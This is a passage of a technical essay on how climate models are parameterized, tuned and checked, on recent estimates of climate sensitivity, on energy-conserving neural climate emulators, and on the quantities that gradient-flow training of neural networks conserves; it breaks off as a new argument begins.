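A parameterization is a closure for processes smaller than a model's grid cells. In 1964, Manabe and Robert Strickler used one of the simplest to represent convection, the overturning of air heated from below. Radiation alone would make temperature fall so steeply with height that the air would overturn. Wherever the temperature falls by more than 6.5 K per kilometre, their scheme resets it to that rate without changing the total energy. For example, two layers of equal mass one kilometre apart, at 300 and 290 K, become 298.25 and 291.75 K.

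The scheme conserves energy, but its rate of cooling with height, 6.5 °C per kilometre, comes from observations of today's atmosphere. In a warmer climate, rising air carries more vapour, which releases more heat as it condenses, so temperature should fall less steeply with height. Newer schemes let this rate change with the climate by calculating how plumes rise and mix with the air around them, but they need a value for the mixing instead.

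Clouds need a rule of their own, because part of a cell can be cloudy even when its average humidity is below saturation. One widely used formula sets the cloudy fraction to

C = 1 − √((1 − h)/(1 − h_c)),

where h is the average relative humidity and h_c is the humidity at which the first clouds form. At a humidity of 90%, the formula gives 29% cloud cover if h_c is 80%, and 37% if h_c is 75%. No conservation law supplies h_c.

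Modellers choose such numbers partly by *tuning*. They run the model under present or pre-industrial conditions, compare the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it emits with observations, and adjust the uncertain parameters until the energy budget is about right. Several combinations of parameters can give the same budget for today's climate but different cloud responses to warming. The knobs in nuclear weapons calculations had the same problem, because a setting that reproduced past tests could fail for a changed design.

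Some modellers have also tuned the response to warming. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described lowering the sensitivity of a German climate model to about 3 K, mainly by changing its clouds, so that it would match the recorded warming. Because they tuned the model to match that record, the match is not independent evidence for the model.

These cloud schemes work with local temperature, humidity and wind, and much of a warmer Earth would locally resemble somewhere warmer on the Earth today. Using them in a warmer world therefore requires less extrapolation than it may seem, just as the beams of a new building can stay within strains that engineers have already tested. But there is no present-day counterpart for the warmest tropical seas, which would become hotter than any open ocean now, or for places where familiar temperatures occur in unfamiliar combinations, such as a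 warmer surface under air that has warmed even more.

The models don't conserve energy exactly. Bimpiri and colleagues examined simulations of an unchanging pre-industrial climate, in which the imbalance should settle close to zero. It ranged across models from about −3 to more than +4 W/m², which can exceed the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A positive value means the model loses energy in its calculations, and a negative value means it creates energy. The error stays nearly constant in most models, so researchers can subtract it before studying the effect of added greenhouse gases. Neural climate models, which learn some or all of these rules from data, can have the same fault.

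### How past projections turned out

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues avoided the problem of tuning by testing projections only against the years after their publication. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with global temperatures up to 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four predicted too much and three too little.

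A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers had assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF,

where 3.7 W/m² is the forcing they used for doubled carbon dioxide. They then calculated the same quantity from observed temperatures and estimates of the actual forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed on temperature alone now passed, and one that had passed now failed.

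The best-known case is the middle of three scenarios that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Per unit of forcing, the model therefore warmed about 21% too much (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). This is within the uncertainty, so the projection is consistent with observations on this measure.

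Only John Mitchell's 1970 projection moved the other way. It predicted the temperature accurately, but Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and its forcing too small, and these errors cancelled. The 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider failed both tests because its treatment of radiation left out two processes, including the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. Schneider found the mistakes himself, and a later version with Starley Thompson did much better.

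Schmidt says there is no obvious single way to make the correction, because some kinds of forcing warm the planet more than others and the true forcing is uncertain, especially the cooling from *aerosols*, small airborne particles that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. This uncertainty also makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. The formula assumes that temperature rises in step with forcing, which fails if forcing stops growing, because the ocean continues to warm. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing was roughly constant after 2000, and that scenario failed the test, although the other two from the same model passed.

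Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for doing no better than a forecast of no change. The average score was 0.69 both on temperature alone and after the correction. The correction increased the number of projections that passed but did not bring them closer to observations on average.

In a comment on Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected that the two of Hansen's scenarios closest to reality had both predicted too much warming. He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but said that people should judge a forecast against what happened. His objection is fair as an assessment of how well the 1988 paper predicted the temperature of 2017. The corrected comparison is more useful for deciding whether to trust the models' physics, because nobody can calculate future emissions from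 physics.

Even the corrected record is only a weak test of the cloud feedback that determines the eventual warming, though it tests the energy budget well. Many of the early models were simple energy-balance calculations. Commenting on the article, the climate scientist George Tselioudis said that even models with no real ocean circulation and only rudimentary clouds had captured the warming trend. Over a few decades, the slow warming of the ocean also hides much of the difference between high and low climate sensitivity.

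### The growing energy imbalance

The imbalance N is another check on the models. A model with the right forcing and feedbacks should match both the observed rate of energy absorption and the observed temperature.

The energy imbalance N is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two large flows. Satellites detect changes in N well, but their estimates of its overall size can be wrong by several W/m². Scientists correct these estimates using conservation of energy. About 89% of the excess heat goes into the ocean, 6% into land, 4% into melting ice and 1% into the air, so they can calculate the average imbalance from measurements of how fast the ocean is warming.

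*State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) puts Earth's energy imbalance at about 0.5 W/m² in the 2000s and about 1.25 W/m² over the past decade. Over the whole Earth, 1.25 W/m² is roughly 30 times the rate at which people use energy. With an imbalance that size, the Earth would continue to warm even if the forcing stopped growing. Closing it would take about another 1 K of warming if climate sensitivity is 3 K, and about 1.6 K if it is 5 K.

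Most models did not predict such a fast rise in the energy imbalance. Bimpiri and colleagues compared satellite data for 2001 to 2025 with 30 models. The average imbalance was consistent with observations in 13 models, but only 10 had an upward trend consistent with observations, and two had a downward trend. For the period since 1985, the trends in 22 of the 30 models were inconsistent with observations. A summary in Eos magazine of an earlier paper by Mauritsen and colleagues described the imbalance as almost double what models had predicted.

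The models look better when compared with observations year by year. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 simulations, many of them repeated runs of the same model with different random weather. Every observed annual value fell within the simulations' range, including the record 1.8 W/m² in 2023. An earlier comparison, with one run per model, had found 2023 outside the range.

One model came very close to the observed trend, but probably by accident. Its imbalance hardly rose before or after 2015, but jumped upwards between the two periods, where one simulation was joined to the next, apparently because the second left out volcanic particles. Bimpiri and colleagues had suspected that how models handled these particles might also explain why most of them underestimated the rise, but found evidence of this in only a few models.

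Ceppi and colleagues say the reasons for the discrepancy are unclear, though changes in low clouds over the sea and in clouds along storm tracks account for much of the observed rise. Air pollution has fallen faster than the models assumed, so aerosols reflect less sunlight. Natural swings in the Pacific may also have contributed, or clouds may amplify warming more than most models show. Only the last of these explanations would imply a higher climate sensitivity.

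### The 2026 estimates of climate sensitivity

Bimpiri and colleagues also used the average imbalance to estimate sensitivity. A more sensitive planet radiates less extra heat for each kelvin of warming, so it should have a larger imbalance at a given temperature. Models with sensitivities between 3 and 5 K matched the observed average best.

In *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi used satellite data from 2002 to 2023 to work out how the radiation that clouds reflect or trap varies from month to month with temperature, humidity, wind and other local conditions. They assumed that the same relationships would hold in a warmer climate. To check this, they fitted the relationships to simulated twentieth-century weather in 16 climate models and predicted how clouds in those models would respond to quadrupled carbon dioxide.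 The predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the simulated responses. This is good evidence that the method can extrapolate within the models, but clouds in the models follow parameterizations that may not describe real clouds.

The method gave a cloud feedback of 0.64 ± 0.32 W/m² per kelvin when applied to real observations, with less than a 0.5% chance that clouds reduce warming overall. Converting this feedback into a climate sensitivity was harder. A statistical relationship across the 16 models gave 4.92 K, while another method with 46 models gave 3.70 K, partly because the 16 models had a higher average sensitivity. Combining the new cloud feedback with evidence from historical and ancient climates gave 3.35 K.

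Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, studied a process that works against warming. As cold clouds warm, liquid droplets replace some of their ice and reflect more sunlight than the ice did. From satellite measurements of cloud ice, they estimated that this offsets about 0.43 W/m² per kelvin, compared with an average of 0.18 in the models. The larger offset lowered their central estimate of climate sensitivity from 3.2 to 3.0 K.

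Ancient climates offer evidence from a warmer world. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air contained roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does today. Recent reconstructions put the Earth then about 4.1 K above its pre-industrial temperature, up from an earlier estimate of 3 K. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues estimate the forcing at 3.9 W/m², of which 2.2 came from greenhouse gases and the rest from smaller ice sheets, different vegetation and other changes in the land. The climate had time to nearly reach balance, so N was roughly zero and λ was about −3.9/4.1, or −0.95. With their forcing of 4.0 W/m² for doubled carbon dioxide, that would mean a sensitivity of about 4.2 K.

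But the Pliocene ocean warmed in a different pattern. The North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean warmed especially strongly, partly because the ice sheets were smaller, and this reduced low cloud cover. Cooper and colleagues ran five atmospheric models with both patterns and found that λ is about 0.37 more negative for modern warming. The same arithmetic then gives about 3.0 K. Their full calculation, which adds evidence from the last ice age and other sources, gives 2.8 K. The correction is larger than most of the disagreements between recent estimates and is quite uncertain (± 0.32). It also comes from models with parameterized clouds, so even evidence from ancient climates depends partly on how modellers represent clouds today.

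Uncertainty about aerosols limits the use of recorded warming, though warming seems a more direct guide to climate sensitivity. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, cite a range of 0.6 to 1.6 W/m² for the cooling from aerosols. Suppose all other forcings add up to 4 W/m². *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts average human-caused warming over 2016 to 2025 at 1.24 K, and the energy imbalance over the same period was about 1.25 W/m². These figures give a sensitivity of about 2.2 K if aerosol cooling is at the weak end of the range and about 4.2 K if it is at the strong end.

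Boardman and colleagues therefore estimated the *transient climate response*, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. This is smaller than the equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming. Among 31 models, those that warmed more after 1975 also had a higher transient response. Applying this relationship to observed temperatures up to 2024 gave 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K. Including the record years 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly. Hausfather expects 2026 to end at about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 67% chance of a new record. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, accounts for part of that warmth.

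| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud observations, 16 models (Wilson Kemsley and colleagues) | 4.92 K | 3.42–6.42 K (90%) |
| Cloud observations, 46 models (Wilson Kemsley and colleagues) | 3.70 K | 2.22–5.18 K (90%) |
| Cloud observations with other evidence (Wilson Kemsley and colleagues) | 3.35 K | 2.46–4.98 K (90%) |
| Cloud ice (Zhou and colleagues) | 3.0 K | 2.5–3.7 K (likely) |
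| Ancient climates with other evidence (Cooper and colleagues) | 2.8 K | 2.1–4.0 K (90%) |
| Energy imbalance (Bimpiri and colleagues) | none given | 3–5 K |

The central estimates differ, but a sensitivity a little above 3 K lies within every range except the first. The first estimate also has the weakest support, since it relies on a few models with unusually high sensitivity. Because the estimates share models and data, their overlap is weaker evidence than overlap among six independent measurements would be.

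The remaining uncertainty matters less for this century than for the long run. Under moderate emissions, Cooper and colleagues project 2.5 °C of warming by 2081–2100, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. Under very high emissions, Boardman and colleagues project about 4.3 °C late in the century. The 1.8 °C gap between the two central projections is wider than the 1.3 °C spanned by the 90% range for moderate emissions.

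## What happens when a neural climate model is made to conserve energy

A physical climate model starts from the conservation laws and adds rules for clouds and other small-scale processes. Researchers can also train a neural network to imitate a climate model and then add a conservation law to it. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (Zanna, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) mentions more training data and imposed constraints as remedies for networks that break physical laws. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. An energy constraint helped the networks a little in unfamiliar climates, but more varied training data helped far more.

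### Climate emulators

A *climate emulator* is a fast model that reproduces the behaviour of a full climate model. The term covers both simplified physical models and networks that learn from data (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026, *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*). Clark and colleagues work with the second kind, which runs about 100 times faster than the physical models it imitates.

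They built on the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 450 million parameters that divides the atmosphere into eight layers and the globe into cells one degree wide. It takes in the current state of the air, the sea surface temperature, the sea ice, the sunlight and the carbon dioxide concentration, and predicts the state of the air six hours later. It then uses that prediction as the starting state for the next step, for as many steps as the user wants.

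Clark and colleagues trained their emulators on output from SHiELD, a physical model related to the US government's weather forecasting model, so they could check any prediction about an imaginary climate by running SHiELD under the same conditions. A prediction that agrees with SHiELD may still be wrong about the real atmosphere, because SHiELD has its own errors.

### How the constraint works

Nothing in an ordinary neural network makes it conserve any quantity exactly. In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the climate emulator ACE2 and ran it without its usual constraints. Within three days the mass of dry air drifted by more than 1%, and the network predicted negative rainfall over a third of the globe.

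Developers prevent this with a *corrector*, a fixed calculation that adjusts the network's prediction after each time step. ACE's correctors remove negative rainfall, restore the mass of dry air, and multiply rainfall everywhere by a common factor so that the water budget balances. Clark and colleagues added one for energy. They approximate the energy of a kilogram of air as

e = c_v T + L_v q + gz,

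where T is the temperature, q the water content and z the height. The constants are the heat capacity c_v, the heat of evaporation L_v and the strength of gravity g. If E is the total for the air above an average square metre, its change over a time step Δt must satisfy

ΔE = (F + H₀)Δt.

F is the net flow of energy into the atmosphere through its top and the surface. H₀ is the rate at which SHiELD erroneously creates energy, 1.13 W/m², so the emulator reproduces that error.

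If the prediction doesn't satisfy this equation, the corrector changes the temperature by the same amount everywhere so that the equation holds. An imbalance of 10 W/m² over six hours comes to 216,000 joules per square metre. Warming the air above a square metre by 1 K takes about 10 million joules, so the correction would be about 0.02 K.

This is a weak constraint, because the network also predicts most of F, including the infrared radiation that escapes to space. The predicted temperatures and energy flows can agree with each other and both be wrong. Global energy conservation also fixes only one combination of the about two million numbers that the network predicts at each step (temperature, water content and two components of wind for eight layers in 64,800 cells). A physical model usually applies its conservation laws in every cell.

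### Two earlier failures

One earlier version of ACE was trained on SHiELD simulations of the years 1940 to 2020. When researchers warmed the sea surface by 4 K everywhere but left carbon dioxide at historical levels, the emulator warmed the air over the sea only slightly and cooled the land. In another test, they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and let the sea warm as it had historically. The emulator then warmed the air near the surface by about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, which was too little.

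Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in the training data, so the network could not tell their effects apart. Suppose that land warms by 1.5 K whenever the sea warms by 1 K, and that carbon dioxide always rises by one unit at the same time. The formula

land warming = a × (sea warming) + b × (rise in carbon dioxide)

then fits the data perfectly for any a and b that add up to 1.5. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, warming the sea alone by 4 K warms the land by 6 K. If a is −0.2 and b is 1.7, the fit is just as good, but the land cools by 0.8 K. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, point out that each input can stay within its familiar range in such a test while the combination is new.

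The other earlier version, from *ACE2-SOM* (2024), included a slab ocean, a simple layer of water that warms and cools but has no currents. It was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, and it did well at three times that level. Its training data included high carbon dioxide only with a warm ocean, and it failed when researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In SHiELD the lower atmosphere warms gradually with the ocean after such an increase, but the emulator's atmosphere jumped almost at once towards its final state and gained energy that had no source.

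### Four versions of the emulator

Clark and colleagues ran new SHiELD simulations to break this link. Sea temperatures rose steadily by 1 K a year for five years, while carbon dioxide changed to a new random level every 30 days. Across nine such runs, carbon dioxide ranged from a quarter to 16 times the recent level.

They then trained emulators with and without these data, and with and without the energy constraint. They trained each of the four versions twice, from different random starts, on 90 years of data, for a total of eight networks. The table shows how the versions responded when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled.

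| Training data | Without energy constraint | With energy constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sea temperature and carbon dioxide linked | Changes too fast, though less so than *ACE2-SOM* | Slower, but still too fast |
| Independent data included | Matches SHiELD closely and nearly conserves energy | Matches SHiELD closely |

The constrained version without independent data still had not reached the right climate after ten simulated years. The unconstrained version with independent data had about the right energy imbalance on average, though the imbalance fluctuated more than SHiELD's. This version had learned to conserve energy approximately by imitating a model that conserves it.

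Warming the sea by 4 K gave a similar result. The version with both the independent data and the constraint differed from SHiELD's warming pattern by only 0.22 K (root mean square), and removing the constraint made no consistent difference. Clark and colleagues used two random starts per version, so they could have missed a small benefit from the constraint. Another emulator, described in *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025), also conserves dry air, water and energy, but it is too cold at high latitudes when the sea is warmer than in its training data.

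The independent data largely removed the need to extrapolate, rather than teaching the network to do it. They included seas up to 5 K warmer than usual and carbon dioxide well above four times the recent level, in many combinations, so both tests fell largely within the new training range. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) gives the rule that training data must span the combinations of conditions in which people will use the emulator. The quadrupling test still required some extrapolation, because its slab ocean responded to the emulator, whereas Clark and colleagues had set the sea temperatures during training.

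### Balanced budgets that hide errors

When carbon dioxide quadrupled, global rainfall in the *ACE2-SOM* emulator also fell by almost 1 mm a day, roughly a third of the total. Rainfall should fall a little at first, because extra carbon dioxide reduces the rate at which the air loses heat, but this drop was about ten times too large. Most of it came from the moisture corrector, which makes any increase in the air's water content equal evaporation minus rainfall. The network had moistened the air much too quickly without enough extra evaporation, so the corrector removed rain, which satisfied the conservation law exactly but moved the error from one variable to another.

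A corrector can also hide a network that is getting worse, as Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) found in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*. They continued training the CAMulator emulator with a corrector that rescaled its rainfall, and measured the rainfall error only after the correction. The water budget balanced at every step, but over 18 passes through the data the network predicted less and less rain, so the correction grew from about 2% to 24%.

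If P is the predicted rainfall map and Q the total that the water budget requires, the corrector delivers

C(P) = Q × P/(sum of P).

Doubling the uncorrected rainfall P everywhere leaves the corrected rainfall C(P) unchanged, so training did not penalize a wrong total. When Chapman and colleagues scored P instead of C(P) and penalized any imbalance in it, the correction fell below 1% within one more pass. In shorter trials, either change alone prevented the problem. They studied only one emulator and do not claim that ACE2 has the same fault, but ACE2's published checks could not have revealed it.

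Zhang and colleagues switched the energy corrector on and off in the networks that Clark and colleagues had released. They measured the error in one-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard test in weather forecasting. In the two networks trained with the corrector, switching it on reduced the error by 4% and 32%. In the two trained without it, the effect was below 0.1%. These figures come from only four starting dates, but they suggest that a network can come to depend on its corrector. If so, a balanced energy budget is poor evidence that the network has learned to conserve energy.

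### Year 506

Clark and colleagues also ran their main emulator, which had both the constraint and the independent data, for 1,000 simulated years in each of four climates. Three runs stayed stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the north-south wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, and within a year almost all the water there disappeared. The air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years, although nothing outside the atmosphere had changed.

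They don't know why. Tests with the other versions suggest that neither the energy constraint nor the new data was the main cause. The constraint could not rule out such a shift, because the atmosphere can settle at a different temperature if the network also predicts different energy flows. The first 500 years of the simulation showed no sign of trouble.

### Adding the missing physics

Physicists can calculate how carbon dioxide heats and cools the air, so an emulator doesn't have to learn this. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a version of ACE trained only on the conditions of 2010, with no carbon dioxide input. At every six-hour step, they used a standard radiation program to calculate how extra carbon dioxide would change the temperature of each layer of the atmosphere, and added that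 change to the emulator's prediction.

The standard ACE still got the rainfall response wrong. It calculates rainfall from information about the whole globe, and Mahesh and colleagues suspect that it mishandled a small, nearly uniform heating because weather never heats the whole globe evenly. They changed the network to calculate rainfall in each place from the air above that place and its immediate neighbours. With the same training data, the changed network matched the physical model's global change in rainfall over a month, even for carbon dioxide levels far above any in recent history.

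The model did extrapolate in carbon dioxide, and it worked because each local step stayed within familiar conditions. Quadrupling carbon dioxide changes the temperature of the lower atmosphere by only about 0.1 K a day, far less than ordinary weather does. Engineers can predict how a new building will behave for much the same reason. The result covers only the first month, with the sea temperature fixed. Over decades the sea would warm, and the air might leave the familiar range.

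Yao and colleagues applied a similar idea to Clark's constrained network, but used no independent data. They held the network's carbon dioxide input constant, added the calculated heating separately, and briefly retrained the network on the original data. This reduced its error by 18% in a test where carbon dioxide quadrupled and by 32% in one where carbon dioxide varied at random. The change made little difference in milder tests.

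### Choosing the training data

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues asked which simulations an emulator should learn from in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026). They used a simple network that predicts global temperature from emissions. Their program trained the network on one invented emissions scenario, measured its errors on other scenarios, calculated how small changes to the invented scenario would reduce those errors, and repeated the process.

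A network trained on a single scenario designed this way outperformed one trained on six standard scenarios. Greenhouse gases and air pollutants rise and fall together in the standard scenarios, and the network trained on them overestimated how much sulphur pollution cools the Earth. Emissions in the designed scenarios swing between large positive and negative values, which makes them useless as forecasts but exposes the separate effects of greenhouse gases and air pollutants.

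The results still depended on which tests the scenarios were designed for. Scenarios designed for gradual changes in carbon dioxide emissions did not improve predictions on idealized tests that included a sudden quadrupling, and scenarios designed only for the idealized tests made predictions for gradual changes much worse.

### Seasons as a test

It is impractical to wait forty years to see whether an emulator works in a warmer climate, so Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose training on one season and testing on another. To check this substitute, they trained up to 200 small networks in each of four regions to predict monthly rainfall. In three regions, the networks that performed best on a different season also tended to perform best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025.

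They then tested seven kinds of network that replace a climate model's parameterizations. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each network's error in a new season by the error of a similar network trained on that season. Across 336 trained networks, this ratio generally rose as the new season's conditions differed more from the training conditions.

For radiation at the surface, they also tried a physical formula with only 38 adjustable numbers. It treats clear and cloudy skies separately and uses only the relevant inputs for each. The formula lost much less accuracy than the networks when the season changed, but it was less accurate to begin with. A set of small networks, divided in the same way, fell in between. It held up better than the other networks in new seasons and was more accurate than the formula in the training season. Clear and cloudy skies occur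 all year, so a new season is partly a new mixture of cases already seen in training.

The method depends on someone knowing how to divide up the problem. Carbon dioxide also hardly changes between winter and summer, so an emulator could pass the seasonal test and still confuse the effects of carbon dioxide with those of a warm sea.

### Learned systems outside climate science

Any learned system can make that mistake if two of its inputs varied together in training. Yao and colleagues give the example of chemistry experiments in which the amount of catalyst is always a fixed fraction of the main ingredient. A network trained on these experiments may predict well until someone changes the amount of one substance without changing the other.

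Clark and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply elsewhere, because it needed a simulator that could vary the inputs separately and supply the correct outputs. Even for the climate, observations cover only one recent history, in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together.

Their experiment also tested only a single global energy balance, so it doesn't show that conservation laws are useless to learned systems in general. A law that held in every cell would rule out far more errors. But they knew in advance which quantity to conserve and how to calculate it from the network's output. Nobody has identified a corresponding quantity for a network that writes text or chooses actions.

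## Conserved quantities in neural-network training that behaviour does not reveal

An idealized form of neural-network training exactly conserves certain combinations of the network's parameters, whatever data the network learns from. For a very small network, we can find these combinations by hand. But we learn much less about a trained network from their values than we learn about a machine from its energy, because two networks with different conserved values can give the same output for every input.

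### A network with two parameters

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use the example of a network with two parameters, u and v, that computes f(x) = uvx. Suppose the right answer is always 6x, so training has to bring uv to 6, and take ½(uv − 6)² as the error. Ordinary training changes the parameters in separate steps. In *gradient flow*, the idealized form, they move continuously down the slope of the error:

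du/dt = (6 − uv)v and dv/dt = (6 − uv)u.

The rate of change of u² is 2u(du/dt), which is 2(6 − uv)uv. The rate for v² is the same, so u² − v² stays constant. Other training data would change the factor (6 − uv), but both equations share it, so u² − v² would still be constant.

| Start (u, v) | Function at the start | u² − v² throughout | End (u, v) | Function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2x | 3 | (2.77, 2.16) | 6x |
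| (1, 2) | 2x | −3 | (2.16, 2.77) | 6x |

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give a formula for the end point. If both parameters start out positive, u² ends at (c + √(c² + 4a²))/2, where c is the conserved value and a is the target for uv. With c = 3 and a = 6, u² ends at about 7.68, so u is about 2.77.

The two trained networks give the same output for every input. A quantity is *behaviourally silent* if it can differ between two such networks, as u² − v² can.

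### From symmetries to conserved quantities

Doubling u and halving v leaves uv unchanged. A change to the parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged is a *parameter symmetry*. Andrew Saxe and his colleagues had found conserved quantities in networks without ReLUs by 2014. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general way to derive such quantities from symmetries, modelled on Noether's theorem. Moving the parameters along a symmetry keeps the error constant, like walking along a contour line on a hillside. The steepest way down is always at right angles to the contour, so gradient flow never moves the parameters in the symmetry's direction.

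| Change that leaves the error the same | Where it occurs | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the same number to a group of parameters | Just before a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Their sum |
| Multiplying a group by a common factor | Just before batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's input to a standard spread | The sum of their squares |
| Multiplying one group and dividing another by the same factor | The weights into and out of a ReLU | The difference between their sums of squares |

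The last row covers the two-parameter network. It also gives one conserved quantity for each hidden ReLU in a larger network, because doubling a ReLU's incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, U₁U₂…U_q x, with no ReLUs between them. For each neighbouring pair, gradient flow conserves the whole matrix UᵢᵀUᵢ − Uᵢ₊₁Uᵢ₊₁ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If each Uᵢ is a single number, the conserved quantity is u² − v² again. With ReLUs between the layers, gradient flow conserves only the diagonal entries of this matrix.

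*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the list to attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. An attention layer has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. Q and K affect the result only through the product QᵀK, and V and O only through VᵀO. Gradient flow therefore conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ, even when the layer is part of a deep network.

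Even so, the conserved quantities fix only a small part of what training can change. An attention head with four 64-by-768 matrices has 196,608 parameters. Its two conserved matrices are symmetric and have 2,080 independent entries each, for a total of 4,160, or about 2% of the parameter count.

### Symmetries that conserve nothing

In physics, symmetry under rotation gives conservation of angular momentum. In gradient flow, a rotational symmetry can give no conserved quantity, as Nguyen and Montúfar show with the network f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V are 2 by 2 matrices. The network has eight parameters and four independent continuous symmetries, but training conserves only three independent quantities. The symmetry with no corresponding conserved quantity rotates the two hidden units into each other, replacing U with UR and V with VR for a rotation R.

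Noether's theorem does not apply directly, because gradient flow does not come from a Lagrangian. Gradient flow does conserve a quantity h if, at every point, the symmetry moves the parameters in the direction in which h rises fastest. A rotation cannot meet this condition, because h would have to rise all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value.

This condition also covers symmetries that the 2020 method did not. For example, the network f(x) = w₁e^(2w₂)x is unchanged if w₂ increases by s and w₁ is divided by e^(2s). This symmetry does not meet an extra condition that Kunin and colleagues' theorem requires, but gradient flow still conserves w₂ − w₁².

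Marcotte and colleagues had already worked out in 2023 how to count the conserved quantities, and so how to prove that a list is complete. A conserved quantity must stay the same when the parameters move in any direction that a single dataset could produce, or in any further direction that training could reach by switching between datasets. Switching can add directions in the same way that a car, which cannot move sideways, can get closer to the kerb through a few short moves forwards and backwards with the wheels turned. For the 2 by 2 network, single datasets move the parameters in four independent directions and switching adds a fifth. The network has eight parameters, so there are three independent conserved quantities.

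They proved that the known lists of conserved quantities are complete for two-layer linear and ReLU networks, apart from some exceptional parameter settings. Nguyen and Montúfar proved the same for multi-head attention. The question is still open for deep ReLU networks, although numerical checks on small examples have generally found no additional conserved quantities.

### How real training breaks the laws

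Real training takes steps of finite size. In the two-parameter network, a step of size η multiplies u² − v² by exactly

1 − η²(6 − uv)².

From (2, 1), a step of 0.1 leads to (2.4, 1.8) and reduces the conserved value from 3 to 2.52. A step of 0.01 reduces it only to 2.995. The smaller step has a hundredth of the error, but training needs about ten times as many steps, so the total error falls roughly tenfold. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for training on random batches of data, provided the gradients stay bounded. With a constant step size, the expected error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

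Many engineers also use *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero at a rate λ. This makes u² − v² shrink as e^(−2λt), so training erases the difference between the two starting points. With λ = 0.01, both runs end at u = v = 2.447, and the network computes 5.99x.

*Momentum* adds a share of earlier steps to each new one. The changes in u² and v² no longer cancel, because part of each step depends on where the parameters were earlier. Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how step size, weight decay and momentum change the conserved quantities, and tested them on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly, so these quantities can be predictable even when they are no longer conserved. With very strong momentum, one of them oscillated like a weight on a spring, as the equations predicted.

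The popular training method Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately. A simplified version moves every parameter at the same speed in whichever direction reduces the error. Starting from (2, 1), u and v rise together until they reach (3, 2). Training therefore conserves u − v but not u² − v², which grows from 3 to 5. For larger linear networks and for attention layers, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that this version conserves nothing.

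Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps, without momentum or weight decay. They compared the drift of each conserved difference, such as the one between the query and key matrices, with the drift of the corresponding sum, which is not conserved. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, but for the value and output matrices in two layers this was true only for the first 5,000 steps. The training conditions favoured conservation, so the laws probably hold less well in most commercial training.

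### Why outputs do not reveal the conserved values

Even if training followed gradient flow exactly, there is a general reason why its conservation laws would not limit a network's behaviour. The argument is an inference from the definitions that Marcotte and colleagues published in 2023, not a theorem in their paper.

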